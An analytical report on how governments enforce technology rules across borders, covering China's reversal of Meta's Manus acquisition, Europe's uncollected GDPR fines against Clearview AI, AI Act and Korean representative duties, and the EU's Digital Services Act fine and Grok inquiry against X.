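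If the group no longer owned anything important in China, the government needed a bolder argument that the technology was still Chinese even though its owner was not. Chambers finds support for this in the wording of the order, which refers to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company. On this reading, officials treated the product, the technology and the team as one continuous thing, whichever company owned them. But "project" may mean only the deal, as it seems to in the phrase "the Manus acquisition project", which appears in the state news agency Xinhua's English report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026).

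Jurisdiction can instead be based on sales. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, although the US authorities were largely content with it. The Commission had jurisdiction because the companies together had worldwide sales of more than €5 billion and each had sales of more than €250 million in Europe. Companies can work out in advance whether they meet such a test, and under it a company that never enters a market is not subject to that market's rules. Meta had said that Manus would stop operating in China, so future sales there would have given Beijing very little basis for jurisdiction.

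A company cannot get rid of its origin in the same way. Manus launched in 2025, and its development in Beijing by Chinese engineers is a fairly strong example of the "genuine connection" that international law requires. The connection would be much weaker if the same founders built something new in Singapore in 2030. Chinese law has no clear point at which its reach ends, so it is difficult for buyers to know which companies are safe to acquire.

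The United States has made comparable claims. In 2020 it ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, three years after ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, an app with many users in the United States. That case had a more obvious connection to the United States than the Manus case had to China, because it involved American users, their data and a business still operating in the country. A later law forcing a sale went to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2025 and gave its reasons. In China, Meta had no court where it could challenge the decision, and it was given no reasons it could dispute.

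The outbound investment provisions have since given China a firmer legal basis. According to Freshfields' *PRC's first overarching outbound investment regulation*, they let the NDRC and the commerce ministry review investments abroad that may affect national security, including later transfers and sales of the assets. Penalties include fines and orders to sell. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that the founders' presence in China may be enough to give the government jurisdiction, even if they do not live there permanently. A startup that moved from China to Singapore today could therefore face one review when it left and another when it found a buyer, although the government has not yet published thresholds and procedures.

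### Why the companies complied

Chinese officials could not seize shares in Singapore or search Meta's offices in California. Zhou mentions sanctions related to a company's official credit record as one consequence of ignoring a review decision, but these would do little to deter a company of Meta's size. Meta still gave up Manus, even though it said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

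China's strongest leverage was probably over Manus's executives, because an AI startup is worth little to a buyer if its leaders cannot come to work. If the Wall Street Journal's report is right, two of the executives Meta needed were in China and had been told to stay there. This was advice rather than a formal ban, but few people would risk ignoring it.

Chinese authorities could also reach Xiao's stake in the Beijing company, if Xiao still held it. Investors who do other business in China had reason to help reverse the deal. Meta had interests in China too, because Chinese exporters buy a lot of advertising on its social networks, even though China blocks them. None of the parties has said which of these considerations decided the matter.

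China has since written more of this leverage into its rules. Since 15 September, the authorities have been able to stop citizens who have broken export control or technology trade rules from leaving the country if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. They need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could harm national security or an investigation, according to The New Indian Express' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026), so someone could learn of it only at the border.

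Other restrictions seem to have no such condition. Some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel since earlier in 2026. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) recounts a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. The number of families affected is unclear, and nothing public connects this restriction to the founders of Manus. But a founder whose family needs permission to travel has more reason to follow a ministry's advice.

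The order was less effective at recovering know-how. Meta had access to Manus for about five months, and its engineers would keep whatever they learned about how the product works, even if Meta returned the shares and deleted the files.

### Founders, investors and the government's reasons

Critics expect the order to hurt the industry it is meant to protect, and Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted a chill in China's AI sector. Venture capital funds invest in many startups, most of which fail, and rely on selling the few successes at a high price. If American companies can no longer buy those successes, a fund will pay less for a stake or invest elsewhere. Founders with international plans may also leave China before they have built anything, according to the Bloomberg report that InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026)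 summarises.

Manus's own recovery is evidence to the contrary. Its October funding round reportedly valued it at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). Investors in China will evidently pay well for a famous company that has to stay. The round is weaker evidence about unknown startups, and funding statistics will not include founders who leave early or never start a company.

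The government has not explained the order. In January its commerce ministry said that it supported mutually beneficial business across borders, but that companies had to follow Chinese law. Zhou, of the Beijing law firm JunHe, names four likely concerns: the transfer of important technology, the transfer of data, an apparent attempt to avoid regulation by moving to Singapore, and competition with the United States. Chambers adds an argument about fairness, that startups benefit from China's infrastructure and its inexpensive engineers and electricity, then sell the result to a large American company that may only want to remove a competitor.

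The avoidance concern is the most convincing of these as a legal argument, because a review would be pointless if any company could escape it by registering in Singapore. The fairness argument is too broad. It would justify similar restrictions in most countries, since they also pay for the education and infrastructure behind their startups, yet few of them forbid the founders to sell.

The immigration authority defends the exit rules as narrow. It told the state newspaper Global Times that they will not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). An unnamed professor in the same article stressed that a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. These limits are real on paper, but they would reassure engineers more if it were clearer which AI technologies need a licence,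 and if the separate travel approvals followed the same test.

### Model weights that Chinese companies publish

China stopped Meta from owning Manus, but it lets Moonshot and DeepSeek publish model weights that anyone, including Meta, can download for free. These policies conflict less than they appear to, because downloading the weights does not give Meta the developer's team, its training data or much of the know-how needed to build the next model, and the developer remains in China. Buying Manus would have given Meta the team and control over what it built next. Free models also win users abroad for Chinese technology.

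The policy could change. Chinese officials have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, The Straits Times reported on 8 July in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had added to the pressure for limits. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November suggests that the government had not imposed a general ban by then.

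Beijing may not need a new law to restrict the export of AI models. Its export-control catalogue already restricts "vulnerability discovery and mining technology", which officials could try to apply to a model good at finding security flaws. They could also add model weights as a separate category. The July 2025 revision took effect the day it was published, while the EU can wait years for other countries to agree on an addition to its list. A Chinese restriction would come too late for models already published, but it could be very effective for future ones because the developers, their staff and their families are mostly in China.

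## Clearview AI: fining a company with no office in the country

China probably got its way over Manus because some of the people Meta needed were within reach of Chinese officials. European data-protection authorities have had no such leverage over Clearview AI, a New York company that sells facial recognition to police forces and security agencies. Five of them fined it between 2022 and 2024. Four of those fines are final, and by October 2025 Clearview had reportedly paid none of them. The fifth, from the UK, is still in the courts.

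Clearview's programs search public web pages for faces. An algorithm turns each face into a set of numbers, which the company stores with the picture and a link to its source. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back the closest matches. The company claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* explains that a photograph alone is not biometric data under the GDPR, but the numbers that the algorithm extracts from it are. Companies may process such data only in a few cases, for example with a person's explicit consent, which Clearview did not ask for.

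### The five fines

| Country | Date | Amount | Orders | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data of people in Italy and stop collecting more | Nothing by October 2025 |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Delete UK residents' data and stop collecting more | Nothing; appeal pending |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data and stop processing it | Nothing by October 2025 |
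| France | 20 October 2022 and 10 May 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop processing and delete the data within two months | Nothing by October 2025 |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024, announced 3 September | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations | Nothing by October 2025 |

The French regulator, CNIL, fined Clearview twice for ignoring an order from December 2021, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. With the first fine, CNIL set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Clearview failed to comply after a new deadline, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. The second penalty of €5.2 million therefore corresponds to 52 days of non-compliance.

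The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. Many reports give a figure of about €100 million, which probably includes up to €5.1 million in extra penalties that the Dutch authority set for failing to comply with its orders. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. It did not challenge the other EU decisions either.

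Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with Italian journalists, found in April that Clearview had paid nothing toward its fines. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that in October noyb still described the fines as unpaid.

Clearview does not appear to have deleted the data either. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is a French citizen. This is true but matters little, because the GDPR protects people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality. Clearview could also have considered the problem before it collected the pictures. Still, if it cannot separate people in the EU from everyone else, it may have to delete most of its database to comply with a deletion order.

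### Whether the GDPR covers Clearview

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR covers a company without an establishment in the EU if its processing is related to offering goods or services to people there, or to monitoring their behaviour there. DeepSeek offered an app to people in Italy, which made its case fairly simple. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so regulators have to rely on the monitoring provision. The UK kept nearly the same wording after Brexit and is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine in court.

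The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, it found that the company's activities were within the GDPR's territorial scope but outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it covers. Article 2 excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal thought this applied because Clearview served foreign police forces and security agencies. On that view, British data-protection law would not apply to a private company that sold searches of British people's faces to foreign governments.

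On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal set this decision aside. According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges decided three points of interpretation:

- The exclusion in Article 2 covers only activities that EU member states have reserved for themselves. A private company does not benefit from it merely because its clients do the work of a state.
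- Monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that somebody can later use it to profile a person. Nobody has to be watching.
- Processing can be "related to" monitoring even if a different organisation does the monitoring.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine was justified. Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection authority. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December.

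*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the written argument published by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the case. The charity argues that Clearview must lose if the judges find that the company itself monitors people in the UK. If only its clients do, the judges have to decide whether Clearview's processing is related to that monitoring. Clearview argues that even if it is, the regulation does not cover services to foreign states. The charity replies that only states can claim state immunity, and a contractor cannot claim it because its customers are states.

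*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says a deletion order could end its business. The denial has some merit, because a database of photographs does not itself track anyone. But the company may lose even if the judges accept that point, because Article 3 covers processing "related to" monitoring and does not say who has to do the monitoring. A police officer who uses Clearview to find out where a suspect has been, and with whom, is plainly monitoring someone.

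A British judgment would not bind EU courts, which have not had to decide the question because Clearview never asked them to. In *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, written for the board of EU data-protection authorities, Kastlová (2024) calls the regulation's reach "controversial at best" under international law. The effects doctrine requires conduct abroad to have a substantial effect at home, but the GDPR can apply to a foreign website with a handful of European users. Her objection is weaker against Clearview because its database has affected millions of Europeans.

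### Why American courts would not collect the fines

If Clearview loses in London, the ICO will still have to collect the fine from a company in New York. Greece's foreign ministry sent the Greek decision against Clearview to the country's consulate in New York, where the company has its legal address, but a consular document from September 2024 records that "no representative showed up to receive it". A Greek official told Solomon "We don't expect to get the payment" and said the authority had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic weight.

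Even a successful delivery would probably not have changed that. If the Greek authority asked a New York court to make Clearview pay, the court would apply American law, because states have no general duty to enforce each other's administrative decisions. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments for taxes, fines or other penalties. They treat a judgment as a penalty if its purpose is to punish rather than to compensate for a loss. A GDPR fine is meant to punish the company and deter others, so it would almost certainly count as a penalty. Kastlová explains that getting a Greek court to confirm the fine first would not help, because its purpose would be the same.

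The rule dates back to at least 1825, when Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." It follows from the limits on jurisdiction to enforce, because a court that collected foreign fines would be using its own officers to enforce another government's policies, which its own country might reject. Most countries have a similar rule, so BIS could not expect a French court to collect an export-control fine either.

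Countries can agree to make exceptions by treaty, but no treaty between the United States and European countries does so for data-protection fines. The existing arrangements offer less:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of American privacy law, has cooperation agreements with the Dutch and Irish authorities. They are not legally binding and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit.
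- Under the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, the FTC can act against American companies that have promised to follow certain privacy principles. It covers only companies that join voluntarily, and it does not help to collect a fine that a European authority has already imposed.
- Treaties on mutual legal assistance do bind the United States, but they cover only criminal matters.

Guido Scorza, a commissioner at Italy's regulator, said in April 2025 that he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially and hoped that an American judge could then issue an enforcement order, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. Notification is a necessary step, but Kastlová's analysis gives little reason to expect the order, because she found no case in which an American court had enforced a foreign country's penalty out of courtesy.

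Compensation is more likely to be enforceable than a fine. Wyrick Robbins' *Could data subjects or EU supervisory authorities use the US court system* explains that if an EU court awarded damages to people in Clearview's database, they could potentially enforce the judgment in the United States. An Arizona court once recognised a Canadian securities regulator's order for the costs of an investigation, because those costs were also compensation. But a person whose holiday photograph is in the database may find it hard to prove a loss worth suing for.

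American plaintiffs have got further with American law. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims against Clearview, many of them under an Illinois law on biometric data. The company did not have enough cash for a usual settlement, so the plaintiffs got a stake worth 23% of its future value. They valued the stake at about $52 million. European regulators might therefore have struggled to collect nearly twice that amount in cash, even with the help of American courts.

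### Customers, directors and prosecutors

Regulators have also turned to Clearview's users, who are easier to reach. The Dutch authority warned that organisations in the Netherlands break the law if they use Clearview, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. In 2021, Sweden's data-protection authority had already fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used the service without authorisation. An authority can collect such a fine in its own country. Penalising users helps keep Clearview out of the European market, but it doesn't stop the company from collecting Europeans' photographs and selling searches to American customers.

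The Dutch authority is also investigating whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and don't, as Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported. An American court would be no more willing to collect a fine from a director than from the company, but a director may own property in Europe or want to travel there.

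In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes certain misuse of personal data a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. If prosecutors took the case, they could use EU-wide criminal procedures and, in principle, ask the United States for help under treaties that can't be used for administrative fines. But they would have to prove intent, and American authorities might refuse to help against a company that works for American law enforcement. Managers could still be arrested if they visited Europe, which is probably the complaint's most realistic threat.

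### An address inside the country

Clearview has also ignored Article 27 of the GDPR, under which it should have appointed a local representative.

Unless the open-source exemption applies, Article 54 of the AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative must:

- check that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties,
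- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market,
- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, if the Office gives reasons for its request,
- cooperate with the Office when it acts on the model.

The provider must also let the Office contact the representative instead of the provider. This would have solved Greece's problem with the consulate. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why, which gives it some independence from the provider.

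An AI developer's representative does not have to pay the developer's fines. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine only the provider, and it does not seem to allow a fine even when a model's representative neglects its own duties, although representatives for high-risk AI systems can be fined for that under Article 99. Courts have read the GDPR similarly. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the High Court in London held that people could not sue a representative for breaches by the company it represented. A practical reason for this is that few law firms would take on the role for a modest annual fee if they might owe 3% of an AI developer's worldwide turnover.

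South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a similar duty on larger foreign companies. A company without an address or office in the country must appoint a representative if it passes any of several thresholds, such as an average of a million daily users in Korea or 10 billion won (about $7 million) in annual sales from AI services. The representative submits the results of the company's safety measures to the government and helps with questions about high-impact AI. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, the Act treats the violation as the company's.

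In South Korea, a company that fails to appoint a local representative can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This is little threat to a company with a million Korean users. Under the EU's AI Act, the same failure could cost a large developer 3% of its turnover.

A fine for having no representative in the EU is hard to collect from a company with no presence there. The Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses, €525,000 under the GDPR for failing to appoint a representative. Kastlová used this as her main example of a fine that a European regulator could probably not collect in the United States. Under the AI Act, the Commission could also ask a model's provider to appoint a representative and, if it refused, to withdraw the model. Withdrawal would matter to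 a company that sells in Europe, but such a company has good reasons to appoint a representative anyway.

### X: a company within reach

The Commission has better options against X, Elon Musk's social network, which has a subsidiary in Dublin and sells advertising across Europe. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission, X misled users by selling the blue tick, which had once shown that an account was genuine, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data.

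Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can have such a fine enforced in any member state. The national authority may check only that the decision is authentic. The fine can then be collected like any other debt, for example by seizing money in a bank account. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. An appeal does not by itself suspend the duty to pay, but the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee instead until the court rules.

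National fines can take much longer to collect, even when the company has plenty of assets in the country. Ireland's data-protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, mostly on large technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin. By September 2026 it had received barely €20 million, less than half a percent of the total, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, which companies can delay by appealing. The Irish authority will probably get its money if it wins, but the Greek authority cannot expect to.

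The US government treated the fine on X as political. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "an attack on all American tech platforms". On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what the US considered discrimination. The Trade Representative named nine possible targets, including SAP, Spotify, DHL and the French AI company Mistral.

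A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had been a leading supporter of the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. None of the people or companies on either list could reverse the fine, but officials may have the lists in mind when they decide on the next one.

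The Commission replied that the decision on X had nothing to do with censorship and that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU. It strongly condemned the travel bans, asked the US government for an explanation, and said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if necessary to defend its right to regulate.

The Commission also opened a case about Grok, the chatbot built into X. Around the start of 2026, X users had been getting Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before introducing Grok's features in the EU, and extended an older inquiry into X's recommendation system. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because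 the images were spreading on a very large platform and because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models.

X had already restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people in mid-January. That change cannot be credited to the Commission alone, because British and Californian authorities were also investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. But X changed its product within weeks, while Clearview had still not shown that it had complied with France's December 2021 order when France penalised it a second time 17 months later.

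The American threats evidently did not stop the Commission from opening the Grok inquiry or from announcing its fine on Google in July. It is harder to know whether they have made the Commission slower or more lenient. The case against X took two years to reach a fine, but most of that time passed before the threats of December 2025.
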